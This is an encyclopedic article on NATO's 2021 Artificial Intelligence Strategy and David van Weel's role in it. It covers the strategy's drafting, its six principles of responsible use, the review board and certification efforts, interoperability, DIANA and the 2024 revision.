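# David van Weel and NATO's 2021 Artificial Intelligence Strategy

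## How the strategy was prepared and launched, 2020 to 2021

On 21 October 2021, NATO's defence ministers agreed on the alliance's first Artificial Intelligence Strategy. It covers how the member states, then 30, should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) for defence and guard against hostile uses of it. NATO released a summary the next day but has not published the full text. A revised strategy followed in July 2024. The Dutch official David van Weel headed the part of NATO's staff that prepared the 2021 strategy, and he became one of its main public advocates.

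### Van Weel and his division

Van Weel, who is from Rotterdam, began his career in the Royal Netherlands Navy. According to *David van Weel*, a profile by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, he served on frigates, was an exchange officer in the British Royal Navy, and then moved to the Dutch defence ministry, where his last post was policy director. From 2016 to 2020 he advised Prime Minister Mark Rutte on foreign policy and defence. He became NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges on 1 November 2020 and stayed until 2 July 2024, when he joined the Dutch government. He has been a minister since then, first of justice and security, then of foreign affairs, and since February 2026 of justice and security again.

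At NATO, van Weel led the Emerging Security Challenges Division, part of the civilian staff at the alliance's headquarters in Brussels. The division covered cyber attacks, terrorism, energy security, data policy and "hybrid" threats, which mix military pressure with means such as disinformation. It also covered what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), the new technologies that the alliance prioritizes. The division later became the Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division.

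NATO had much of the organisation for its AI work in place before van Weel arrived. *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence* (Christie 2022) dates two small units within the division to 2019: an Innovation Unit, to speed up the adoption of new technology, and a Data Policy Unit, to work out how NATO should treat data as a strategic resource. Edward Hunter Christie was deputy head of the Innovation Unit until he left NATO in 2020.

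### How NATO adopts a policy

The division could write a policy but could not adopt one. NATO decides by consensus, without votes. As NATO describes the procedure, members consult until all of them can accept the result, and this rule applies to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's principal political body, and to every committee beneath it. A draft may come from the staff, the Secretary General or a member state. The chair of a committee circulates it to all the allies, their delegations comment on it, and it moves up once they have settled their differences. The Council often works from reports and recommendations that reach it in this way, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*.

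*NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, explains that a proposal passes by consensus if no government states an objection, so a government can let through a decision it might not have voted for. Greece, for instance, was plainly uncomfortable with going to war over Kosovo but did not object. The briefing also stresses that governments have ample opportunity to supply their own wording. An agreed NATO text is therefore a poor guide to what any one official or government wanted. Thirty delegations had the chance to alter the AI strategy, and a given sentence may have survived because nobody minded it enough to object.

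### From the 2019 roadmap to a missed summer date

The decision to single out AI also predates van Weel. At a meeting in London in December 2019, NATO's leaders agreed a roadmap for seven technologies: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies and space. NATO's online overview, *Innovation and technology*, lists two further steps before work on the AI strategy became public. In July 2020 Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg set up a group of 12 outside experts to advise on the new technologies. In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed a general strategy for all seven, called "Foster and Protect".

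"Foster" meant that Allies were to encourage a coherent approach to developing and adopting dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. "Protect" meant that they were to defend themselves against hostile use of the new technologies and guard their own technologies and innovators against interference by rivals.

In an interview on 4 March 2021, published by the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET (2021), van Weel said that NATO would eventually write a separate strategy for each of the seven areas, but that data and AI were the ones "we will pick up with speed". He expected to release the AI strategy by the summer and said it was meant to let NATO and its members start writing AI into their military requirements. He expected the data and AI strategies to cover technical standards, principles of responsible use and export controls. The summary that NATO released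 in October does not mention export controls, so they were either dropped during the negotiations or appear only in the unpublished text. "Foster and Protect" was still an internal document in March, and van Weel said that a "public-friendly version" was on its way.

The same month, he also told Politico that the strategy would give allies a platform to test whether their AI was "up to NATO standards", according to VentureBeat's *NATO launches AI strategy and $1B fund as defense race heats up*.

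By April NATO officials were preparing questions for the member states. Van Weel went through some of them at an online event held by the Estonian defence ministry, C4ISRNET reported. They included whether AI-enabled systems fall under NATO's legal mandates, whether a given system is free of bias, and whether an operator can find out why an autonomous vehicle does what it does and turn it off if it behaves unexpectedly. Another was whether the manufacturer or the operator is accountable after an accident with such a vehicle.

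Five of the strategy's eventual six principles are already recognisable here: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, governability and bias mitigation. Only reliability is missing, and a NATO article had named it the previous November, so the headings seem to have been largely in place by the spring. Van Weel said that allies had "agreed that we need principles of responsible use". How strictly the principles should bind different kinds of system remained open. He suggested that an algorithm sifting data in a back office at headquarters and an autonomous weapon would face different levels of scrutiny.

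Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, thought this approach was a mistake. He told C4ISRNET that regulators spend too much effort on defining autonomy and matching the definitions to possible uses. He would rather assume that the machine can do everything and ask what role people are supposed to play. His objection to a graded scheme is fair, because the grades depend on definitions that governments dispute and that technology soon makes outdated. It is weaker against van Weel's questions about explanation and switching off, which already concern what the human operator can know and do.

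The outlet expected a heated debate before NATO's summit on 14 June about which military uses of AI the alliance should permit and which it should disavow. VentureBeat noted that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had developed technology for autonomous weapons, while Belgium and Germany had voiced concern about it. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, reported that most European members other than France and the Netherlands announced little or no use of AI in defence.

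Van Weel kept the project in public view during these months. He was a keynote speaker at *The Road to the NATO Summit*, an event on the coming strategy held by the Washington-based Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The other keynote speaker was Gilman Louie of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that the US Congress had created to recommend policy. Christie had been the Innovation Unit's liaison with the commission's staff in 2020, and NATO next commented publicly on the timetable in connection with a conference that the commission held.

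On 13 July 2021, a month after the summit had passed without an AI strategy, NATO (2021) reported that it was "currently finalizing" the text and that principles of responsible use would be at its core. Ministers did not agree on the strategy until October, so the alliance missed van Weel's summer target. NATO's notices from July and October do not explain the delay. Disagreement over autonomous weapons may have contributed, as may the ordinary work of getting 30 governments to accept the same wording.

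### Agreement and launch

The ministers met in Brussels on 21 and 22 October. Besides the AI strategy, their agenda included a new overarching defence plan, new targets for national forces, Russian missiles, and the aftermath of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to *NATO Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2021), the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's brief for legislators from the member states. NATO (2021) announced that ministers had agreed the strategy on the first day, together with the alliance's first policy on the use of data. On the second day Stoltenberg presented the strategy to the press, after announcing a new fund for technology companies and describing DIANA, a planned network of accelerator sites and test centres. The transcript, *Press conference* (Stoltenberg, 2021), records questions from nine journalists about Taiwan, nuclear weapons, Ukraine, Turkey, relations with the European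 Union, Afghanistan and Montenegro, but none about AI.

The summary that NATO released that day gives the strategy four aims:

- to provide a foundation for NATO and its members to lead by example in developing and using AI responsibly for defence;
- to speed up the adoption of AI in military capabilities and improve interoperability, the ability of different allies' forces and systems to work together;
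- to protect and monitor the allies' own AI technologies and their ability to innovate;
- to identify and guard against threats from the malicious use of AI by states and non-state groups.

The strategy treats putting the principles of responsible use into practice as a matter of security policy, under its third aim, though a reader might look for it under the first.

Van Weel explained the strategy publicly. At a media roundtable on 27 October, covered in C4ISRNET's *NATO ups the ante on disruptive tech, artificial intelligence* (2021), he announced a review board with representatives of every ally, which the strategy's published summary does not mention. On 7 December he introduced the strategy at a webinar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said there, "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot". He wanted publicity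 in this case partly to "bridge a gap of distrust" in military AI, because he had often shared panels with people who told him they did not trust it. He could also say that all 30 allies had signed on.

### Who wrote it

The closest public text to an early draft of the strategy is "Artificial Intelligence at NATO: dynamic adoption, responsible use", an article in the alliance's magazine *NATO Review*. The NATO Library dates it 24 November 2020, eleven months before the ministers' decision and just over three weeks after van Weel took office. Its introduction identifies the writer as the deputy head of the Innovation Unit, the post Christie held when he left NATO in 2020.

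Two passages of the article have close counterparts in the summary. One is a classification that Christie took from a 2019 report by the RAND think tank on AI in the US Department of Defense. "Enterprise AI" runs systems such as payroll and personnel in tightly controlled settings, where a failure puts nobody in immediate danger. "Operational AI" works in the field, for example controlling an unmanned vehicle, and its failures may be lethal. "Mission support AI", such as tools for logistics or intelligence, falls in between. The summary uses the three terms in the same sense, promising responsible use of AI "across the enterprise, mission support and operational levels", but does not define them.

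Christie treated the three levels as a scale of risk, which could help NATO set priorities and decide what its principles should require of different systems. Van Weel followed the same logic in April 2021 when he compared back-office software with autonomous weapons. The summary instead states that the principles "apply across all types of AI applications", and it sets no stricter or looser requirements for any level. The full strategy may set different requirements, but the published evidence suggests that the allies settled for one set of general principles for all systems, which was easier for 30 governments to sign.

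The other counterpart is in the wording of the principle of governability. Christie wrote that such a principle might require the technical ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The summary's version repeats the phrase about unintended consequences word for word, also covers disengagement and deactivation, and adds a requirement of "appropriate human-machine interaction". The shared wording is weak evidence of who drafted the strategy. Christie presented the idea as implied by "certain national principles", and the ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 contain almost the same clause, so NATO's drafters could have taken it directly from there. According to the summary, its principles build on "Allied approaches" and on work in international forums.

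The article also covers only the first two of the strategy's four aims. Christie organised it around adopting AI quickly and governing it responsibly. He mentioned rival powers as competitors in a race to adopt technology, but he did not discuss how to protect allied AI from sabotage or how to defend against hostile AI. Those two aims match the second half of "Foster and Protect", the framework that ministers endorsed in February 2021. The strategy most likely combined that framework with the Innovation Unit's thinking of 2020.

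Firmer evidence of Christie's role comes from a biographical note, Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Edward Hunter Christie*. It lists him as lead author of NATO's internal policy papers on AI and on autonomous technologies in 2020, and as "lead consultant to NATO" for the development of the AI strategy in 2021, by which time he had left the staff and founded a consultancy. Speakers commonly supply such notes themselves, and "lead consultant" could mean anything from general advice to drafting whole sections. Still, the note is consistent with the other evidence. Four days after the ministers' decision, *NATO Review* published an article by Z. Stanley-Lockman and Christie introducing the strategy. In a later account, Christie does not claim authorship of the strategy and says only that NATO "sought to establish a consensus" on principles that built on national commitments.

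Van Weel's public role is well documented, but there is hardly any record of his part in the drafting. He directed the division and advised the Secretary General on its subjects. He announced that AI and data would come first among the seven technologies, described the questions for the allies during the consultation, and spoke for the strategy before and after its adoption. NATO has released neither the drafts nor the comments of the 30 governments, so there is no way to tell which passages he wrote or changed, if any, or what the allies struck out. In the remarks that reporters quoted that year, he says "we" about the work and claims no part of the text as his own.

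## The six principles of responsible use and how they were to be checked

The most concrete part of the summary that NATO published in October 2021 is a list of six principles of responsible use. The allies and NATO committed themselves to follow them for every AI application they develop or consider deploying, at all stages of its life. In outline, the principles and their practical demands are these:

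- Lawfulness means that people develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, "as applicable". A developer would have to find out early which legal limits a system must respect, and a commander would have to use it within them.
- Responsibility and accountability mean that people apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and that a human being clearly answers for the outcome. A commander could not blame the software.
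- Explainability and traceability mean that an application is "appropriately understandable and transparent". Developers would have to record their sources and methods well enough for NATO or a national authority to review them.
- Reliability means that an application has an explicit, well-defined use, and that someone tests its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. A commander who puts it to a different use can no longer rely on the tests.
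- Governability means that people can interact with a system as its task requires, notice unintended consequences and step in when it misbehaves, for instance by switching it off. Developers have to build in these abilities, and commanders have to leave someone in a position to use them.
- Bias mitigation means taking "proactive steps" against unintended bias in applications and data sets, for example bias related to gender or ethnicity. The word "unintended" matters, because a system for recognising tanks has to treat tanks differently from tractors.

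### What NATO took from the Pentagon

The United States had already written most of the six principles. In February 2020 its Department of Defense adopted five, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, had worked on them for 15 months. Stanley-Lockman (2021) notes in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a survey of allied policies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that officials from "close partner nations" joined the consultations.

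Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes NATO's principles as strongly reflecting the American ones. The similarity is even closer for reliability and governability, where NATO kept whole clauses. The table compares NATO's summary with the American text in *A Closer Look*, an explainer by the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).

| NATO, 2021 | United States, 2020 | What NATO changed |
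|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle | Added the heading |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | Kept "judgment and care"; named accountability as the purpose |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | Added explainability; dropped the clause on who must understand the system |
| Reliability | Reliable | Replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness"; added certification |
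| Governability | Governable | Added human-machine interaction; made switching off one option among several |
| Bias mitigation | Equitable | Dropped the word "equitable"; extended the duty to data sets |

NATO's principle of lawfulness adds less to the Pentagon's principles than it might seem to, because the Pentagon treated existing law as their basis and did not list it separately. An alliance has more reason to list it, since its members have not all joined the same treaties. The phrase "as applicable" lets each ally apply the law that binds it.

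Some of the smaller edits loosen the American text. The Pentagon required "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, in effect a duty to train them. NATO instead requires the application to be "appropriately understandable", without specifying to whom. An army could buy a well-documented system, never teach its crews how it works, and still argue that it had met this principle, though it would struggle to meet the one on judgment and care. The Pentagon also required the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, whereas NATO gives these only as examples, requiring the ability "to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation".

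### Van Weel's autonomous vehicle

Van Weel asked whether the operator of an autonomous vehicle can find out why it acted as it did and switch it off, which illustrates what the principles require in practice. If an army's driverless supply truck suddenly left the road during a convoy, its operator would need to be able to do both.

The operator needs a usable answer within seconds, perhaps that the truck mistook a shadow for a crater. Investigators will later need the sensor records, the software version and the data its developers trained it on. Careful record-keeping can provide these. Answering the operator is harder, because the truck would probably recognise obstacles with a neural network, a program that produces a result from a mass of calculations and not from stated reasons. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from van Weel's own division,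 still listed AI's "black box" nature among the main challenges because it affects the trust of commanders, users and the public. Simona Soare, a senior lecturer at Lancaster University, told the trade magazine Defence and Security Systems International that there is "no formula" for putting the principle of explainability into practice.

Switching the truck off remotely requires a radio link, which an enemy may jam, so the developer has to decide what the truck does when it loses contact. A truck that stops on a road under fire may also endanger everyone behind it. NATO's looser wording helps here because handing control to a human driver would count as a step too.

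The other principles apply to the same incident. If the developer tested the truck only on dry roads and the commander sent it out in snow, the commander exceeded its defined use. If the truck recognises pedestrians less well in the country where the army is operating than where the developer collected the training images, the developer has a bias problem. If it injures a civilian, lawyers will ask whether its use was lawful. The principle of accountability requires a human to be responsible, but does not specify whether that person works for the manufacturer or operates the truck.

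### The same principles for payroll and weapons

Van Weel's idea of graded scrutiny is compatible with a single set of principles if the grading happens later, which the summary allows. NATO described the principles as a foundation for "more detailed AI best practices" and promised a risk or impact assessment before it deploys an AI capability. The list also repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", so a reviewer can apply stricter standards to a weapon than to a payroll program.

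Angshuman Kaushik, a researcher in AI policy, criticized this vagueness in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Kaushik argued that terms such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" need explaining. The objection is sound, because nobody can check whether a system meets these terms until someone has defined what is appropriate for each use.

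Others had tried to do so. Stanley-Lockman reproduces a French scale that ranks algorithms by how critical they are, and a risk matrix from Australia, a US ally outside NATO. The survey also includes an example of how such grading can go wrong. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE examined eight uses of AI in a combat aircraft system that Germany, France and Spain were planning. The engineers judged three of them ethically "relatively uncritical": cyber security and resilience, operator training, and lower costs over the system's life. Stanley-Lockman objected that the Pentagon would regard some of these concerns as relevant or even critical, because security and resilience help make an AI system trustworthy.

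The disagreement supports the view of Frank Sauer, the Munich researcher, that officials should begin with the role of humans and not with types of technology. The finished text partly follows this approach. It does not sort technologies, but it also does not specify what people should do beyond bearing responsibility and interacting with machines in an "appropriate" way. NATO already had more specific ideas. According to Stanley-Lockman, its Science and Technology Organization set up a working group in 2020 on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. The group suggested extending the idea to intelligence, planning and decision support. The phrase does not appear in the public summary.

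Sauer also complained to C4ISRNET that some international organisations start from scratch every time they take up the subject. NATO, however, borrowed heavily from existing work.

### Test centres as a means of verification

At his media roundtable in October 2021, van Weel said the principles "only mean something" if NATO can translate them into how people develop and use AI, C4ISRNET reported. In December he added that they must be verifiable and "baked in" from the first idea to delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

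The argument is that any government can call its own AI responsible, so a sceptic has no reason to believe it without a check that others can follow. Developers also have to know the check in advance, because they cannot easily add an off switch or a record of the training data to a finished product. In April, van Weel had spoken of giving companies a menu of quantifiable principles so that they could work out which ones their products could meet. By December, he hoped that if 30 democracies held industry to common standards, they would influence AI development more widely.

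Laboratory tests suit some of the principles better than others. They can measure how often a truck misses an obstacle and whether it stops on command, but they cannot establish that a commander will show judgment or that an attack next year will be lawful. When NATO's reviewers began turning the principles into checks in 2023, the alliance singled out governability, traceability and reliability.

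Van Weel named two means of verification, test centres and a review board. The test centres were to be part of DIANA, the planned accelerator network, and located alongside universities. Allies developing military AI would have it checked there against NATO's protocols and standards. The summary is more cautious, stating that national test centres "could support" the alliance's ambitions and would develop best practices.

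In March 2024 NATO expanded the network from 90 test centres to 182. DIANA deals with many technologies besides AI, so the total does not show how many centres can test AI, let alone judge it against the six principles. When the allies revised the strategy in July 2024, nearly three years after van Weel described the centres, this kind of checking was still largely a plan. NATO wrote that testing facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application complies with the principles, and that the alliance had to improve its understanding of which testers, laboratories and certification bodies were available.

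In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia began its first campaign to test and validate uncrewed systems. Van Weel's vehicle might well be tested at such a range, but NATO's brief notice of the campaign does not mention the principles.

### The Data and AI Review Board

The review board took a year to set up. Van Weel wanted it to put the strategy into practice and act as a kind of chief data officer, making sure that NATO stored data securely and used it according to agreed rules. He hoped that this would persuade allies to share more of their data. On 13 October 2022 defence ministers agreed to establish the Data and AI Review Board. NATO (2022) announced that the board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI, with quality controls and measures to reduce risk.

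Each ally nominates one board member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. In its summary of the board's mandate, NATO describes the planned certificate as a "process standard". Such a standard covers how a team works. The team might have to show that it had documented its data, run tests and assigned responsibility, but it would not have to achieve a fixed error rate. Until the standard was ready, the leaders of NATO's AI projects would periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Under its mandate, the board must not "raise unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

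The board's most important limit is that it cannot bind member states, which own almost all of the alliance's weapons and vehicles. NATO's own agencies, commands and headquarters must comply with the standard "once issued", while member states "may choose" to use the board's tools. In 2022 NATO itself was trying out AI in cyber defence, climate change and image analysis. NATO's check is therefore compulsory for a data tool at its headquarters but optional for an ally's autonomous weapon, which is close to the reverse of the scrutiny van Weel had suggested in April 2021. Allies may review their weapons under national rules, and some do so thoroughly, but NATO does not carry out those reviews.

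The board first met on 7 February 2023, with nominees from the allies and from Finland and Sweden, which were waiting to join. Lawyers, engineers, soldiers and ethics specialists took part. NATO (2023) expected the board to complete the standard by the end of that year, for use by industry and institutions across the alliance.

NATO does not appear to have announced a finished standard since. Nguyen's slides of May 2024, which list the alliance's milestones on new technologies by year, include the creation of the board but no standard. Two months later the revised strategy called for "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and treated best practice in certification as something still to develop. NATO's official timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of work on the standard in February 2023 but not its completion. NATO may have an internal version,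 but an unpublished standard would do little to build trust among the public and companies, which was one purpose of the certificate.

The board has produced a toolkit for turning the principles into practice, which Defence and Security Systems International reported on around the beginning of 2024. Nikos Loutas, who headed data and AI policy at NATO, told the magazine that the next stage was to apply the toolkit to major uses and adjust it according to the results. In Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, he describes the board's work as giving guidance, setting limits and helping allies to exchange information. Nguyen's slides encourage NATO staff to request assessments of AI applications. As of November 2026 the board still existed, and NATO called it the "focal point" of its efforts to govern AI responsibly. How many systems the board has assessed,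 and whether any failed, is not public.

### A baseline without enforcement

Kaushik had called implementation "the sixty-four thousand dollar question" a month after the strategy appeared, and the history of the standard supports that doubt. Soare made the more basic objection that the principles are voluntary and no mechanism exists to enforce them. The summary does use the word "commit", so an ally that ignored the principles would be breaking a political promise, but it specifies no penalty and no body to judge violations. It also leaves open Kaushik's question of whether a NATO member could itself count as a malicious state actor, for which Kaushik gave the example of Turkey's use of what the commentary called AI-controlled drones in Libya.

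Loutas accepted that the principles must not "remain nice words on paper", and he relied on regular review and dialogue among the allies to prevent that. He rejected the idea that restraint reduces military advantage, comparing the principles to seatbelts rather than brakes. Soare pointed out that commanders will not use software they do not trust, a further incentive that may be stronger than peer pressure. This should encourage reliability and security, but it does less to ensure lawfulness or prevent bias, because a tool can work exactly as its user wants and still harm people it should not.

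The principles are only a "baseline" and do not supersede existing national commitments. This clause mainly protects allies whose own rules are stricter. It is less of a loophole than it may appear, because a permissive policy is hardly a "commitment" that the principles would have to respect. The baseline had most to offer allies with no rules of their own. When Stanley-Lockman wrote in August 2021, only the United States had adopted ethical principles for defence AI, and several smaller allies seemed to be waiting for a common text. The greater weakness is that each government decides for itself whether it has met the baseline.

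NATO could not easily have done otherwise. Stanley-Lockman called it a "non-regulatory body" whose distinctive contribution could be standards, which allies adopt because they help their forces to work together. Stanley-Lockman was close to the project and two months later co-wrote the *NATO Review* article introducing the strategy. *Navigating the AI frontier*, a journal article on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, argues more pessimistically that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, and least likely through formal organisations such as NATO, in part because the border between civilian and military technology has blurred. If that is right, the certification standard mattered more, because it was the main instrument NATO could offer without regulating anyone.

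By 2026 the United States, which had supplied most of the principles' wording, was giving more priority to speed and less to regulatory constraint. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argues that the second Trump administration "cast aside many of the concerns" behind the strategy as it competed with China. The American principles remain, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, still offers programme managers, developers, lawyers and users a toolkit for applying them.

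This affects European governments that buy AI-enabled weapons from the United States. The International Centre for Defence and Security writes that they had assumed these weapons would continue to comply with the shared principles. A completed NATO standard would have given them common questions to ask American suppliers. Without one, they have to rely on the suppliers' assurances or on whatever tests they can run at home.

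## Faster adoption and systems that work together

The strategy's second aim was to speed up the adoption of AI in military capabilities while improving interoperability. The principles of responsible use also served this aim. In the 2021 summary, NATO describes them as a way "to enable interoperability". Speed and interoperability can conflict. Adoption is fastest when each government buys whatever suits it, but 30 governments that do so may end up with systems that cannot work together.

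### What it takes for AI systems to work together

NATO has decades of experience with common standards for air defence, maritime surveillance and data formats. AI is harder to standardise because two systems can exchange data and still interpret them differently. Major General Paul Lynch, the British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, gave an example in May 2026, reported in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). In his example, two allies each train a model on their own satellite images, using their own labels and priorities. Each then sends an intelligence report to a NATO commander, who has to decide which to use because the reports contradict each other.

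Suppose one country's model reports tanks in a wood with 90 per cent confidence and another's finds none. The first country's analysts may have labelled every tracked vehicle a tank, while the second country's labelled self-propelled guns separately. Common labels and metadata (such as when and where a satellite took an image) would resolve that contradiction. Others would remain, because "90 per cent" means little unless both countries tested their models on comparable images and calculated the figure in the same way. The commander also needs some assurance that the tests were competent, since neither country is likely to share its training data.

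Lynch therefore called for common metadata and model documentation, and for agreement on how much confidence a given use requires. The allies would not have to buy the same model to do this.

### When an ally's own rules get in the way

Legal differences can prevent allies' systems from working together even when the technology is compatible. Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, raised this problem in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), before the alliance had an agreed policy on military AI. Several allies had by then published AI strategies in similar language, but Hill doubted that they would agree on how to apply it to a specific military use. France's defence strategy called for sufficient human control, and the Pentagon wanted its systems to be governable. A French and an American officer could each accept both requirements and still disagree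 about whether a person must approve every target.

Hill's main example was data. If data is the "fuel" of AI, it matters who owns it and on what terms others may use it, and Europe and North America had no common legal or policy approach to this. Hill also saw a risk that AI, by shortening the time for a decision, could look like a way around the North Atlantic Council and its rule of consensus. Allies might then turn against the technology just when they needed it.

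NATO has traditionally handled legal differences through what Hill calls "legal interoperability". It expects each ally to follow the laws that bind it, and does not ask them all to adopt one body of law. This works best when allies can divide up the tasks. AI makes the division harder, because one ally's software may select the images that another ally's officers use to choose a target.

An article that CEPA published before ministers agreed the strategy said this could mean that, in a joint operation, one state fields a system that another cannot use, or that the operation becomes impossible. It argued that ethical decisions affect engineering because developers' choices about how to label data, which data to use and what counts as an acceptable outcome depend on what their government has decided about human control and accountability. The article added that the United States and the European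 Union (EU) were diverging in their legal and ethical stance towards large technology companies, which could also become a barrier to interoperability. EU data protection law had already caused difficulties for American firms.

CEPA's article recommended shared NATO principles as the solution, and NATO soon adopted some. Hill's doubt applies to them as well, since each ally can interpret the six principles differently. The argument about the EU is less convincing for armed forces than for companies because, as Hill notes, the European Commission left military AI out of its 2020 white paper on AI. EU rules can still affect armed forces indirectly when they buy software that a company also sells to civilians.

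### Van Weel's case for moving together

Van Weel treated interoperability as NATO's main reason to concern itself with new technology. In a March 2021 interview with Defense News, carried by C4ISRNET, he asked how to keep all the allies "on the same hymn sheet" in communicating with each other and using the same technology. He said NATO had close relationships with the national officials who buy weapons, but innovation was now happening in universities and start-up accelerators.

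In December, van Weel put more weight on speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Western militaries were "late to the party" in creating AI and risked unforeseen consequences if they adopted products made for the commercial market. Governments had regulated the technology after it was widely used and misused. He wanted them to be "early to the party", taking part while developers were still making their choices.

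He combined the two arguments at his October roundtable. He said test centres would help allies keep to common standards as they developed new systems, and the result would be "a common ecosystem where all allies have access to the same levels of AI", C4ISRNET reported.

### DIANA and the Innovation Fund

Two new institutions were meant to bring companies into this ecosystem. NATO's outside advisers had proposed both an investment bank with its own venture capital fund and a research agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Van Weel called these "bold ideas" but said NATO had to take account of its existing structures and the wishes of 30 members. In June 2021 the allies' leaders agreed to launch DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund.

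DIANA sets companies a defence problem and supports those with promising solutions. It opened its first three challenges in June 2023 and that November chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants, according to NATO. By March 2024 it had 23 accelerator sites as well as the test centres. The programme could help interoperability by getting companies to consider several armies' needs early, before changes to their products become expensive.

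Seventeen allies signed up in October 2021 to create the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups, with a planned €1 billion. Neither the United States nor France was among them. Van Weel said that the others had "a variety of reasons" for staying out and that he expected more to join, because "the bus hasn't left the station". Twenty-two allies had committed by the Madrid summit in June 2022, and Finland and Sweden followed after joining NATO. In November 2026 Canada became the 25th participant and the first from North America, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (Dina, 2026) puts total commitments at over €1.1 billion.

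The ally with the largest AI industry thus remains outside the fund. The sum is also small for a fund that covers all of NATO's priority technologies. By comparison, the counter-drone initiative the allies announced in July 2026 is to invest more than $40 billion over five years. The fund may keep a young company in business until an army places an order, but it cannot equip the armies.

### Data as a first step towards trust

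The Data Exploitation Framework Policy, which ministers agreed together with the AI strategy, dealt with the problem Hill had singled out. Under it, NATO treats data as "a shared, strategic asset" and sets goals for people, processes and technology, including "a single logical environment" for the alliance's data. One of the policy's seven principles is "interoperable by design". Another, on analytics, refers to the six principles for AI.

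Van Weel called the policy "step one" towards building the trust that would make allies want to share their data. A government gives up some control when it shares military data, and the agreed rules were meant to make that easier to accept. Without shared data, each ally trains its models only on the data it collects, which leads to the contradictory reports Lynch described.

The policy did not oblige anyone to share data. It left the Council's existing rules on data sharing in place, and data was still in short supply in 2024. Nguyen's slides listed low availability and poor quality of data first among the challenges. The division was then planning a pilot project that would begin with public and unclassified information, possibly about shipping and the seabed. This was a cautious start, but it would let allies practise labelling and sharing data before they risked secrets.

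In February 2025 the Council approved a Data Strategy for the Alliance. NATO plans to have a working "data sharing ecosystem" by 2030, through which allies, companies and universities can share AI models as well as data. The strategy relies on a common metadata standard, and it guarantees that allies keep control of what they contribute. This guarantee fits van Weel's argument, but it also lets an ally withhold the data that others most need.

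### Unequal starting points

Allies started far apart, so "the same levels of AI" was a distant goal. Akilli (2026), in *NATO in the Technopolar World*, finds their national AI policies "strikingly uneven". Canada adopted the world's first national AI strategy in 2017 and Turkey is already on its second, while Slovakia covers AI within a general digital strategy and a few allies have no separate document. The comparison is only a rough guide to military strength, because many of these documents come from economics or industry ministries. Akilli's analysis, published by the Turkish think tank SETA, also presents Turkey as a model for others. Lynch, speaking more directly about military practice, said some members, such as the United States, already use AI to process satellite imagery, while others are only beginning to consider basic questions about its use.

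Shared test centres can show a small ally that a product works, but the ally still needs engineers, computing power and suitable data to use it.

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed that NATO begin with AI that has nothing to do with combat. Her paper *Artificial divide*, written around the beginning of Joe Biden's presidency, gave the examples of logistics, personnel services, health care and predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor readings to estimate when an aircraft part will need replacing. The United States and its European allies disagreed about lethal autonomous weapons, so cooperation on combat systems did not look promising. Work on logistics would be uncontroversial and would let the allies establish joint procedures. Franke thought other forums might be better for work outside military AI, such as data sharing and support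 for research.

The proposal fits the allies' uneven capacities, since small armies also have vehicles to maintain and a mistaken forecast usually wastes money without causing deaths. But it depends on data, and allies that fly the same aircraft would get better forecasts by pooling their maintenance records, so NATO could hardly leave data sharing to others. Success in logistics would also resolve few questions about using AI in intelligence and targeting, where the allies' legal differences are greatest.

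### What the 2024 revision kept and changed

On 10 July 2024, eight days after van Weel left office, NATO published a revised AI strategy at its Washington summit. His division had been working on it that spring, focusing on faster "responsible adoption".

NATO kept the four aims almost unchanged, though the second now promises the "delivery" of uses for AI instead of "proposals" for them. The revision lists nine desired outcomes, among them a workforce ready for AI, more standards and assessment tools, "growing interoperability between all AI systems", and the main elements of a testing system that uses DIANA's centres. It describes these as an update of six outcomes in the 2021 strategy. The public summary of that strategy lists none, so outsiders cannot tell which of the nine are new or how many of the original six the allies achieved.

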